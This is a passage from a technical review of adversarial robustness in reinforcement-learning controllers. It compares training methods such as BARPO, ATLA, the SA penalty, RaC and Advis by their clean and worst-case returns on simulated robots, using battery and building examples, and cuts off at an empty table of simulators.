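
Their *consistency assumption* is that every state within the attacker's reach belongs to this neighbourhood, so no permitted error changes what the controller ought to do.

If that holds, the rest of the argument is short. Take the standard optimum $\pi^*$, which picks the best action for the reported state. By assumption this is also the best action for the true state, so the attacker cannot make $\pi^*$ choose wrongly, and it earns the full optimal return $V^*$ under attack. No other policy can do better:

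$$\tilde V_\pi(s) \;\le\; V_\pi(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) \;=\; \tilde V_{\pi^*}(s)$$

The first step holds because an attacker can always leave the reading unchanged. The standard optimum is therefore best from every state, with or without an attacker, and its clean cost and adversarial regret are both zero.

Li and colleagues also prove that the assumption can fail only within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. They consider such states very rare in complicated tasks.

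Yet standard training aims at this same optimum and produces fragile controllers. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Algorithms such as DQN keep the average error in the estimated $Q$ small, but an attacker exploits the largest error nearby. Suppose a battery controller makes the right choice at every price from 10 to 50 cents except in 20 narrow ranges, each 0.02 cents wide and spaced 2 cents apart. It is wrong in only 1% of hours, so its clean performance is almost perfect. But every price lies within about 1 cent of one of these ranges, so an attacker who can shift the reading by 2 cents can cause a mistake in any hour.

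Li and colleagues proved that this can happen no matter how small the average error is. If the largest error is small, the vulnerable states in their example shrink to a narrow band around the point where the best action changes. They built a training method, CAR-DQN, that aims to reduce the largest error. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the analysis to methods that train the policy directly.

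### How an attacker creates traps during training

If the standard and robust optima coincide, adversarial training should not reduce performance in normal operation, yet it often does so substantially. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* explains why. It proves that standard and adversarial training both converge to a *stationary policy*, one where the gradient is zero, under smoothness conditions that the paper acknowledges deep networks may not strictly meet. In the linear setting of the previous section, any stationary policy was the best controller, but for neural networks it may be far from the best, and the two kinds of training tend to converge to different ones.

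Their smallest example has two states, here called "poor" and "good", and two actions, "work" and "coast". In the poor state, working gives a reward of −0.45 and a 30% chance of reaching the good state, while coasting gives −0.10 and a 1% chance. In the good state, either action gives a reward of 0.50, but the chance of staying there is 80% when working and 1% when coasting. The discount factor is 0.9, and the attacker can report either state as the other. Working is best in both states, so the consistency assumption holds and the controller doesn't need the readings.

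| Policy | Average return, no attack |
|---|---|
| Work in both states | 1.03 |
| Work only in the good state | 0.22 |
| Coast in both states | −0.65 |
| Work only in the poor state | −2.09 |

Standard training can easily improve a policy that always coasts. The policy first learns to work in the good state, which raises the return to 0.22, and then to work in the poor state as well. Under attack, the first step fails. As soon as the controller works more often when the reading is "good" than when it is "poor", the attacker swaps the readings, so the controller works more often in the poor state.

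The controller could avoid this by raising its effort equally at both readings, since swapping them would then have no effect. But as effort rises, the average return falls from −0.65 to about −0.94 before it climbs to 1.03. Every small change from always coasting lowers the return under attack, so gradient-based training keeps the controller coasting. In a simple problem of this kind, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at low-value policies. Getting stuck lowers the clean return by 1.68, and none of that loss comes from lost information.

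The researchers then trained PPO controllers for four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They attacked the readings in six ways, with budgets of 0.05 to 0.15 on rescaled readings. They trained each method 17 times and reported results for the median controller.

| Robot | Standard, clean | Standard, worst case | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, worst case | Fall in clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
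| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 32% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 56% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 72% |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 68% |

Adversarial training improved the worst case on every robot but greatly reduced performance without an attack. On Hopper, an attack that uses estimates of future return to choose false readings raised the hardened controller's return from 2,101 to 3,156. Since false readings cannot improve an optimal controller, this result suggests that the hardened controllers were far from optimal.

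The results on a fifth robot, the more complex Humanoid, are stronger evidence. The adversarially trained controller scored 551 without an attack and 522 under the worst of four attacks, while the standard controller scored 5,227 and 910. Adversarial training lowered the score even under attack, so the loss in clean performance brought no protection. Zhang and colleagues saw similar collapses in 2020. When they attacked PPO during half of its training steps on Hopper, the return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174, and the return under the strongest attack fell from 733 to 42.

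### What BARPO recovers

To remove the traps, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* proposes a two-level method called BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimisation). The attacker in training no longer looks for the reading that lowers the return most. It looks for the reading that changes the controller's behaviour most:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,V_{\pi\circ\nu}\,\big], \qquad \nu(s) = \arg\max_{s' \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s')\big)$$

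Here $V_{\pi\circ\nu}$ is the return when policy $\pi$ acts on the false readings, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A large change in behaviour usually does harm, and the researchers prove a link between behaviour change and harm for small changes and attackers that use gradient steps. But this attacker sometimes changes behaviour in a way that helps the controller.

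In the work-or-coast example, the new attacker swaps the reports whenever the controller treats them differently, even if the swap helps the controller. A controller that starts by always coasting can then improve by working when the reading is "poor", because the attacker shows that reading in the good state. Once it works at that reading most of the time, it also does better by working at the other reading, so training reaches the optimum instead of getting stuck at always coasting.

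The full method adds the standard training objective, so the controller learns from accurate readings as well as false ones. The researchers tested each component separately. Each cell below gives the clean return, then the worst-case return.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial plus standard objective | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
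| BARPO's attacker alone | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| Full BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Full BARPO had a higher clean return than standard training on Hopper and Walker2d. It recovered 94% of the clean return that adversarial training had lost on HalfCheetah and 90% on Ant, leaving its clean return about 4% and 7% below that of standard training. Changing the attacker alone recovered 61% and 53% on these two robots. Adding the standard objective to ordinary adversarial training recovered almost all of the clean return, but its worst-case return was less than half of BARPO's on both. On Humanoid, full BARPO beat the standard controller by 27% without an attack and scored 6,031 under the worst attack. Training BARPO took about twice as long as training with standard PPO.

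A trade-off remains between clean and worst-case return. The weight on the attacked part of the objective can be 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0. On HalfCheetah, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the worst-case return from 749 to 3,436 but lowered the clean return by a quarter, from 5,133 to 3,843. On Ant, the same change increased the worst-case return from 439 to 2,825 and lowered the clean return by 10%.

These experiments do not show whether better training would remove the rest of the cost. The 2024 alignment proof assumes a finite list of actions, but these robots choose forces from a continuous range. The best force usually changes a little with every reading, so the consistency assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

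### Does the assumption hold in energy control?

It fails in the two-price battery example, where a flipped reading changes the best action in every hour.

It also fails, though less badly, for small errors in a continuous reading. If charging is best at 10 cents and idling at 50, the two must tie at some price in between, and an attacker can change the right decision anywhere near that price. The affected states form a band of width $2\varepsilon$ in the price, whatever the other 30 readings are. With an epsilon of 0.05, that is a tenth of the price range. Li and colleagues estimate that the share of affected states is around $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of readings. That share would be negligible for a house with 31 readings, so the estimate is too optimistic when the decision depends on a threshold in a single reading.

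Taken literally, the assumption would require the same action to be best at every price from 10 to 50 cents, because 2-cent steps connect these prices and no step may change the best action. The assumption can hold exactly only if the states fall into separate groups, with gaps too large for the attacker to cross.

The conclusion can hold even when the assumption fails. For the earlier battery with a break-even price of 25 cents, the standard rule was still the most robust because wrong decisions near the threshold cost very little.

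However, small errors in several readings can add up to a large effect on the decision. If the 25 cents is a forecast that the attacker can also shift by 2 cents, lowering the current price and raising the forecast changes the difference between them by 4 cents instead of 2. The attacker can then change the decision in a fifth of the hours, and the loss under attack rises from 3.6% to about 14% of earnings.

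The type of reward also matters. If a household's bill is proportional to the energy it buys, the best battery action is usually to charge at full power, discharge at full power or do nothing, and in most hours small errors in the readings do not change that choice. If a district reward penalises peaks and steep climbs in demand, the best charging rate varies smoothly with the readings, so nearly every error changes it, but usually only slightly. A strict comfort or voltage limit is the unfavourable case, as in the office thermometer example.

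The alignment result does not cover attacks that disconnect power lines, because these change the grid rather than the readings. Any unavoidable loss of performance when no such attack occurs comes from preparing for outages that seldom happen. The size of this loss depends on the grid, and some grid experiments found none.

### Telling lost information from poor training

The drop in performance caused by lost information depends on the problem and the attacker, so it would remain even with perfect training. The drop caused by training difficulty depends on the algorithm, the starting point and the amount of training. Measuring the total drop in clean performance for one hardened controller does not show how much comes from each cause.

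Comparing hardened controllers can show that some of the lost return was avoidable. If one controller does better than another both without an attack and under the same attacks, the difference between their clean returns was not necessary for protection. On HalfCheetah, adversarial training lost 3,636 points of clean return, and full BARPO regained 3,425 of them with a better worst case, so at least 94% of the loss was due to training. The true share could be higher, because a better controller may exist that nobody has trained yet. The estimate also assumes that the attacks were strong enough to find the controllers' errors.

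A controller trained without the vulnerable readings is an easy second comparison. Suppose a standard battery controller saves 20% on ordinary days, a hardened one saves 9%, and a standard one that never receives the price readings saves 12%. An attacker who can falsify only prices cannot affect the third controller, so it still saves 12% under attack. The hardened one saves at most 9% under the worst attack, because the attacker can always leave the readings unchanged. At least 3 of the 11 points of savings that the hardened controller gives up on ordinary days must therefore come from how it was trained.

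An experimenter can estimate the cost of lost information directly by using the simulator to calculate the best action for the true state and for the false states within the attacker's reach. The experimenter then measures the share of hours in which these actions differ and the money lost by taking the wrong one. If both are small, a large clean cost suggests that training is the cause. For a simplified battery with a few price and charge levels, the experimenter can also compute the best policy with and without the attacker, then check whether the neural network gets close to either.

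A wide spread in clean performance between training runs that differ only in their random starting points is also a sign of training difficulty. In the work-or-coast example, some starting policies reach the optimum and others get stuck, although all of them have the same information. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that training is not the problem, because every run may have got stuck in the same way.

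## Which training methods harden a controller, and what sets the cost of each?

Researchers harden controllers in four main ways. They train the controller on false readings, train it against an attacker that also learns, penalise it for reacting strongly to small changes in its readings, or let a simulated attacker interfere with the equipment. In each case, one or two numbers that the designer picks before training largely determine how much performance the controller loses when there is no attack. The scores in this section come from simulated robots, not from batteries, buildings or grids.

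### Training on false readings

The oldest approach alters the controller's readings during training. The controller acts on the altered readings, but its reward depends on the true state, so training discourages policies that overreact to small errors.

The training software can find harmful readings cheaply because it has access to the network's parameters. The simplest attack that Schott and colleagues describe takes a single step along the gradient. In its usual form it is

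$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the action the network would ideally choose, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output $f(x)$ is from that action. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each reading increases the error, and the attack moves every reading by the full budget in the direction that increases it. Stronger versions of the attack take several smaller steps.

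Early work applied this idea to DQN controllers. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2017 method by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added altered states to the past experience that the network learns from. They chose the alterations that most increased the error in the network's estimates of future return.

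The training budget has the most direct effect on clean cost. In the office example, raising the budget from 2 °C to 4 °C doubles the margin the controller keeps below the comfort limit on every ordinary afternoon. Broda-Milian and colleagues set the training budget for their battery attacker based on how much readings typically vary in an attack-free run. They say the budget must let the attacker do real damage without preventing the controller from learning.

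The designer also chooses how much of the training data to attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains groups of agents to find routes, replaces a fixed fraction of the readings in each small batch. It selects which saved version of the controller to release by score under attack, because selecting by clean score could discard the most robust versions.

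*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) found that a half-and-half mix of true and altered readings generally worked well for collecting experience. Altering all of the readings also worked on the HalfCheetah robot, but on Ant, which has 111 readings, it ruined the training of one of the paper's methods because the controller became too pessimistic.

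Attacks can also be added late in training. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) first trained walking robots on recorded data without attacks, then continued training in a simulator that altered the commands to the robot's joints with probability $q$ in each episode. Raising $q$ on a fixed linear schedule reduced performance without attacks, while tying $q$ to a running average of the robot's score limited the loss. The robots were most robust when the test disturbances matched those used in fine-tuning.

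### Training against an attacker that learns

A gradient attack looks for the reading that most disturbs the current decision. It cannot plan ahead, for example by keeping a battery idle all afternoon so that it has nothing to discharge during the evening peak. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced a stronger attacker that learns such plans by reinforcement learning. Its method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps:

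$$\nu \leftarrow \arg\max_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;\; (\pi \text{ fixed}), \qquad \pi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;\; (\nu \text{ fixed})$$

The attacker $\nu$ first trains against a frozen controller $\pi$. The controller then trains against the frozen attacker, and the cycle repeats. Besides the budget, the designer sets the length and number of turns. A long attacker turn makes the attacker stronger, but also more likely to trap the controller in a poor policy, as in the work-or-coast example.

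ATLA needs about twice as much simulated experience as ordinary training, because its attacker has to collect its own. The attacker also has to choose a false value for every reading, which would mean 31 numbers for the simulated house. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-ATLA, whose attacker chooses only a bad action for the controller to take. A gradient step then finds the false readings that push the controller towards that action. For the house, the attacker would choose one number, the battery's charging rate. PA-ATLA produced robust controllers faster than ATLA, using half the original training steps or fewer.

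Nakanishi and colleagues compared ATLA with standard PPO on four robots. ATLA's clean return was 14% lower on HalfCheetah and 3% lower on Ant, but higher on Hopper and Walker2d. Its worst-case return was higher on all four, for instance 3,504 against −128 on HalfCheetah. These losses in clean return are much smaller than the 32 to 72% from adversarial training in the previous section. However, on every robot except Walker2d the researchers also penalised abrupt changes in the policy, so the learned attacker may not be the only reason for these results.

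ATLA gave little protection when Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained it without the penalty and for only 2 million steps. Its clean returns were high, but its worst-case returns were 343 on HalfCheetah, 869 on Hopper and 222 on Walker2d.

Nakanishi and colleagues replaced the separately trained attacker with one calculated from the controller's own estimates of future return. They call the method virtual alternative training (VALT). The attacker picks false reading $s'$ in state $s$ with probability

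$$\nu(s' \mid s) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(-V(s,s')/\tau\big)$$

where $p$ spreads the choice evenly over the permitted readings and $V(s,s')$ is the return that the controller can expect if it sees $s'$ when the truth is $s$. The setting $\tau$ controls how damaging the attacker is. A high $\tau$ makes the false readings nearly random, and a low one makes the attacker pick the most harmful reading almost every time. This version is VALT-SOFT. In another version, VALT-EPS, the attacker uses the most harmful reading with a fixed probability and a random reading otherwise.

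For comparison, Nakanishi and colleagues built an ordinary alternating method around SAC, which trains the controller and the attacker in turn. On Walker2d, its clean return was 40% lower than that of standard SAC, and its worst-case score was only 1,343. They suspect that the controller and the attacker are hard to keep in balance while both are learning. A milder, partly random attacker avoids that problem.

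### Penalising strong reactions to small changes

A controller can also learn from accurate readings while a penalty discourages it from reacting strongly to small changes. Zhang and colleagues proposed this state-adversarial (SA) penalty in 2020:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{s' \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big]$$

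The distance $D$ measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true and the false reading. Changing the weight $\lambda$ moves the controller along the trade-off curve.

The justification is the guarantee from section 2, which limits the damage from false readings by how much they can change the policy. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in its constant and corrected it:

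$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{s'\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy's behaviour under the strongest permitted attack, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant rises from about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$ to $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, so the guarantee is about as loose as before. But it now averages over the states the controller visits, as the training software does.

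The battery with two prices shows how sensitive the result can be to $\lambda$. Charging with probability $p$ when the price reading is low earns $2p$ euros per hour, and the penalty, measured by total variation distance, is $\lambda p$. The best choice is to charge at every low reading, as the standard controller does, if $\lambda$ is 1.9, and to leave the battery idle if $\lambda$ is 2.1. No fixed weight makes a partial response strictly best, even though the trade-off curve includes many of them. In smoother problems, the best policy changes more gradually with $\lambda$.

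Two later methods aim the penalty at harmful changes. Both use *convex relaxation*, which calculates a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for all permitted readings. If the range for the charging rate is 40 to 60% of full power, no attack within the budget can push the rate outside it.

RADIAL (2021) computes the usual PPO loss for a pessimistic version of the policy. That version gives better-than-average actions the lowest probability in the guaranteed range, and worse-than-average actions the highest. WocaR (2022) trains an extra network to estimate the return from each action when attacks continue:

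$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \,\in\, A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', \hat a)$$

$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions an attacker could cause in the next state $s'$. The training loss then favours actions with a high $Q_{\text{wc}}$. A weight sets the strength of either method, as $\lambda$ does for the SA penalty.

Andam and colleagues proved that the damage limits for RADIAL and WocaR both contain the SA penalty and the method's own term, which helps explain why adding the SA penalty to either method makes it more robust. In their tests on HalfCheetah, WocaR alone gave almost no protection, scoring 5,666 without an attack and −89 in the worst case. With the SA penalty, it scored 4,786 without an attack and 4,397 in the worst case. On Walker2d, adding the penalty raised the worst-case score from 185 to 4,444 but lowered the score without an attack by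 25%.

The penalty can raise or lower clean performance. Adding it to RADIAL raised the clean return by 30% on HalfCheetah and 47% on Walker2d, but lowered it by 17% on Hopper.

Training with these losses can also be unstable. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports erratic training curves for RADIAL, WocaR and its own CAR method on Atari games. It suggests that CAR's single loss, which combines clean and robust goals, may sometimes push the policy in a bad direction when a batch contains unusual data. All three methods use a relaxation that is fast to compute but gives wide output ranges, so training may guard against actions that no attacker could cause.

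### Attackers that push on the equipment

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), introduced in 2017, lets the attacker act on the physical system. In the robot experiments, the attacker applies forces to the body, much as the grid attacker described earlier disconnects lines. The controller and attacker share one score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r\big(s_t, a_t^{\pi}, a_t^{\nu}, s_{t+1}\big)\Big]$$

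where $a_t^{\pi}$ is the controller's action and $a_t^{\nu}$ the attacker's. The main settings are the maximum force, the parts of the system that the attacker can reach and the length of each training turn.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, plotted the states a walking robot visited during RARL training. In many of them the robot was low to the ground and hardly moving, and a robot that has already fallen over learns little about how to walk.

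Later methods regulate the attacker's strength. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) increases it on a schedule that the designer writes. QARL starts with a partly irrational attacker and makes it more rational as training goes on. The method of Wu and colleagues, RACER, weakens the attacker when the controller is already in trouble, by changing the attacker's reward to

$$r_{\nu} = -\big(r_{\pi} + \mathrm{risk}(s)\big)$$

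The risk term grows when, for example, the robot's torso drops below a set height. In a building, a comparable term could measure how many degrees rooms are outside their comfort bands. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two networks that SAC uses to estimate returns, because attacks make their estimates diverge.

Wu and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each finished controller. On the Walker-Run task, RACER scored 300, QARL 254 and RARL 258, with standard deviations of around 50 over five runs. Standard SAC scored 261 with no attacker. A strong attacker should only lower a score, so these results are weak evidence that RACER's protection did not reduce its attack-free performance. The runs overlap too much to be sure, and the final comparison gives no attack-free scores for the hardened controllers.

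### Letting the attacker take only part of the return

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim directly at the clean cost. BARPO, from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, changes the attacker's goal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead limits the attacker's strength separately in each situation, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the return that the attacker could take away remains achievable:

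$$Q^{*}_{\text{attacked}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

$Q^{*}$ is the best achievable return without an attack, and $Q^{*}_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable return under the strongest attack within the budget. Suppose a battery could earn 100 euros a month without an attack and 20 under the strongest one. With $\alpha = 0.6$, training may only use attacks that still let the battery earn at least 68 euros. The attack can therefore be large in hours when a mistake loses little money, but has to be small just before an evening with high prices.

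The setting of $\alpha$ also determines how much clean return the controller will give up for a safer action. Ignoring a small correction, it switches only if the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in clean return. At $\alpha = 0.6$ that ratio is 1.5, so giving up 4 euros of ordinary earnings has to save more than 6 euros under attack. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the same loss has to save only more than about 1.7 euros.

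In practice nobody knows the best achievable returns, so a neural network estimates the return for different attack sizes. At each step the software tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one that still meets the condition. It then draws the attack size at random, so that 99% of attacks are no larger than that limit and the average is about a fifth of it.

The researchers trained a SAC controller for HalfCheetah without attacks for 20 million steps, then trained it for another 30 million while attacking its readings. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning at a constant attack size. Each controller fine-tuned at a constant size was robust to attacks of that size but did not handle much smaller or larger ones well. Likewise, in the office example, a 2 °C margin is too small for a 4 °C error and wasteful when the readings are accurate.

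Controllers trained on attack sizes drawn evenly from a range coped with more sizes. The controller trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still, both without an attack and at every attack size in the main test. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 all gave strong results. Under other kinds of attack, specialised controllers sometimes did slightly better at one strength but worse without an attack or under stronger attacks. The evidence covers one robot, three training runs per setting and only attacks on readings.

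### Learning the weight of the penalty

Designers usually find $\lambda$ by training many controllers with different values. Andam and colleagues proposed to adjust it during training, in a family of methods called *Robustness as a Constraint* (RaC). Two of these methods maximise clean return while limiting how much an attack may take away:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

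$\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerance, so $\eta = 0.2$ allows an attack to reduce the return by up to 20%. The software estimates an upper limit $C$ on the loss, using the SA penalty (RaC-SA) or the RADIAL term plus the penalty (RaC-Radial). It then updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(C - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|)\big)$$

with step size $\beta$. The weight rises while the policy is too fragile and falls once it meets the limit. A third method, RaC-Mono, requires only that the worst-case return does not fall from one update to the next.

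A limit on regret can produce a compromise that a fixed weight would not. In the two-price battery, the adversarial regret is $5p$ euros per hour. If the designer tolerates a regret of 1 euro per hour, the best controller charges at 20% of low readings, earning 0.40 euros per hour without an attack and losing 0.60 under one. A tolerance set as a share of earnings would not work there, because even $\eta = 1$ requires $5p \le 2p$, which only an idle battery satisfies.

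The tolerance is also only a rough guide to the actual loss. In the worst case, RaC-SA lost 4% of its clean return on HalfCheetah with a 50% tolerance, but 33% on Walker2d with a 10% tolerance. The upper limit on damage is loose, and the training software leaves out some of the limit's terms and estimates its constants from recent data. The tolerance therefore needs testing like any other setting. A value of 20% gave the most consistent results across robots. On HalfCheetah, under one type of attack, RaC-Radial scored 888 at 10% and 4,680 at 20%.

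### Estimating the worst case from ordinary training data

Adversarial importance sampling (Advis) avoids both a second learner and extra simulation. Andam and colleagues start from data that the controller collects in normal training, and calculate how likely each recorded action would have been under attack. For this they use the same pessimistic policy as RADIAL. They then reweight each recorded run $i$:

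$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigg(\prod_{t} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Bigg) R_i$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data, $R_i$ is the return of the run and $N$ is the number of runs. Good runs that would be unlikely under attack get less weight. Training can raise the estimated worst-case return, shrink the squared gap between the clean and worst-case returns, or penalise the worst-case return only when it falls below the clean return. None of these three losses was best on every robot.

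The weights multiply over time, which makes them erratic. If each recorded action has a 90% probability normally and 50% under attack, a run of 24 hourly actions gets a weight below one in a million. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each run and increases the attack budget gradually. If the budget rises too fast, the pessimistic policy becomes so different from the real one that the weights fall to zero or become extremely large.

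Advis took 1.67 hours to train on HalfCheetah with a batch size close to that of the other methods, compared with 1.18 hours for standard PPO, 2.19 for the SA penalty and 4.57 for PA-ATLA. RaC-SA took 2.5 hours and RaC-Radial about 3.

### How the 2025 and 2026 methods score

Each cell in the table gives the clean return, then the lowest return under any attack tried. Nakanishi and colleagues tested the SAC-based controllers, and Andam and colleagues tested the PPO-based ones. Andam and colleagues used many more attackers, so the PPO and SAC scores are not directly comparable.

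| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, not hardened | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 |
| SAC with SA penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 |
| VALT-EPS, SAC (2025) | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 |
| VALT-SOFT, SAC (2025) | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| PPO with SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
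| RaC-SA, PPO (2026) | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial, PPO (2026) | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono, PPO (2026) | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| Advis, PPO (2026) | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

How much clean return VALT lost depended heavily on the robot. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS lost 45% of SAC's clean return, leaving it at about the level of unhardened PPO (5,917). It lost none on Hopper or Walker2d. Standard SAC already scored 2,979 in the worst case on Hopper, so hardening had little to add there. On Walker2d, the SA penalty from 2020 protected SAC better than either version of VALT, with almost no loss of clean return.

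Learning the weight $\lambda$ improved the SA penalty's results on two of the three robots. RaC-SA raised the worst-case return on HalfCheetah by about 1,000 points without reducing the clean return. On Walker2d, it raised the worst-case return from 401 to 3,866 and lowered the clean return by 6%. On Hopper, it lowered the clean return by 36% without improving the worst case.

The PPO comparison has no unhardened controller, so the table does not directly show how much clean return RaC or Advis loses. WocaR alone is a rough substitute, because it had almost no protection on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Compared with WocaR, Advis's clean return was 16% lower on HalfCheetah, 22% lower on Hopper and 28% lower on Walker2d. RaC-Radial's was 4% higher on HalfCheetah, but 21% lower on Hopper and 13% lower on Walker2d. RaC-Radial's returns on Walker2d also varied widely under attack, with standard deviations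 of 1,300 to 2,000 points.

### What a practitioner can tune

A designer who already has a good standard controller can keep training it while gradually adding attacks, as Ayabe and colleagues did. The settings below then control the trade-off between robustness and normal performance. Raising a setting makes the hardening harsher, except for the tolerance $\eta$ and the preserved share $\alpha$, where a higher value makes it milder.

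| Setting | Used in | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget $\varepsilon$ | Nearly all methods | The controller scores below an unhardened one even under attack, or does well only near the trained attack size |
| Share of attacked experience | Training on false readings, VALT | Clean return stalls or collapses, and recovers with a half-and-half mix |
| Speed at which attacks increase | Gradual schedules, Advis | Clean return drops each time the attacks get stronger, or the weights in Advis explode |
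| Attacker's force or training time per turn | ATLA, RARL | Most recorded states are failures, such as a room that stays outside its comfort band |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | SA penalty, RADIAL, WocaR | The battery does much the same in cheap and expensive hours, and saves little more than an idle one |
| Tolerance $\eta$ | RaC-SA, RaC-Radial | Clean return is good but the worst case is hardly better than without hardening |
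| Preserved share $\alpha$ | Reward-preserving attacks | The chosen attacks shrink towards zero and the controller stays as fragile as before |

If the symptoms are unclear, the designer can make the hardening slightly milder and retrain from several random starting points. If clean performance rises and performance under attack does not fall, the earlier setting was too harsh. If scores vary widely between runs, a slower schedule or a longer run may help more than a different weight.

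## How is the compromise measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

The clean cost is the difference between two scores, so a mistake in either one can create a false cost or hide a real one. A fair comparison takes these steps:

1. State what the attacker can change, in degrees, kilowatts or cents.
2. Choose a simulator that contains the equipment and the kind of harm in question.
3. Choose measures for the whole run, with safety counted separately.
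4. Train the standard and hardened controllers with the same data and the same tuning effort.
5. Run both without an attack, then against several attacks tuned to each controller.
6. Repeat with new random seeds, seasons and buildings.
7. Plot clean performance against performance under attack, with the fallback controller on the same plot.

### A budget in physical units

A building manager should be able to check the threat model. For an office, it might be that the attacker can shift indoor thermometer readings by up to 1 °C and the weather forecast by up to 2 °C in any hour, cannot alter the clock or the electricity meter, and has a year of the controller's past readings and actions.

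Applying the same epsilon (the limit on how far an attack can change a reading) to every reading can make a test unrealistic. When Broda-Milian and colleagues did this in the CityLearn house, the permitted errors in solar output and net consumption were many times larger than the readings themselves, because these two were scaled differently from the rest. They then cut the limit on net consumption from 0.03 to 0.00048 and left the solar output and clock readings unaltered. They also kept each false reading within its normal range, since an impossible value such as negative sunlight would reveal the attack. That rule alone reduced the adversarial regret by more than a third. Tests without such checks exaggerate both the danger of attacks and the value of hardening controllers against them.

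The perturbations used in training also need to match the size of those expected in an attack. In the same study, the adversary used for hardening could shift the price reading by 52% of its range, while the attack designed to escape detection could shift it by only 3%. A controller that relies much less on the price reading because of this training may lose savings that the smaller attack never threatened.

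### What the simulators contain

| Simulator | What it simulates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
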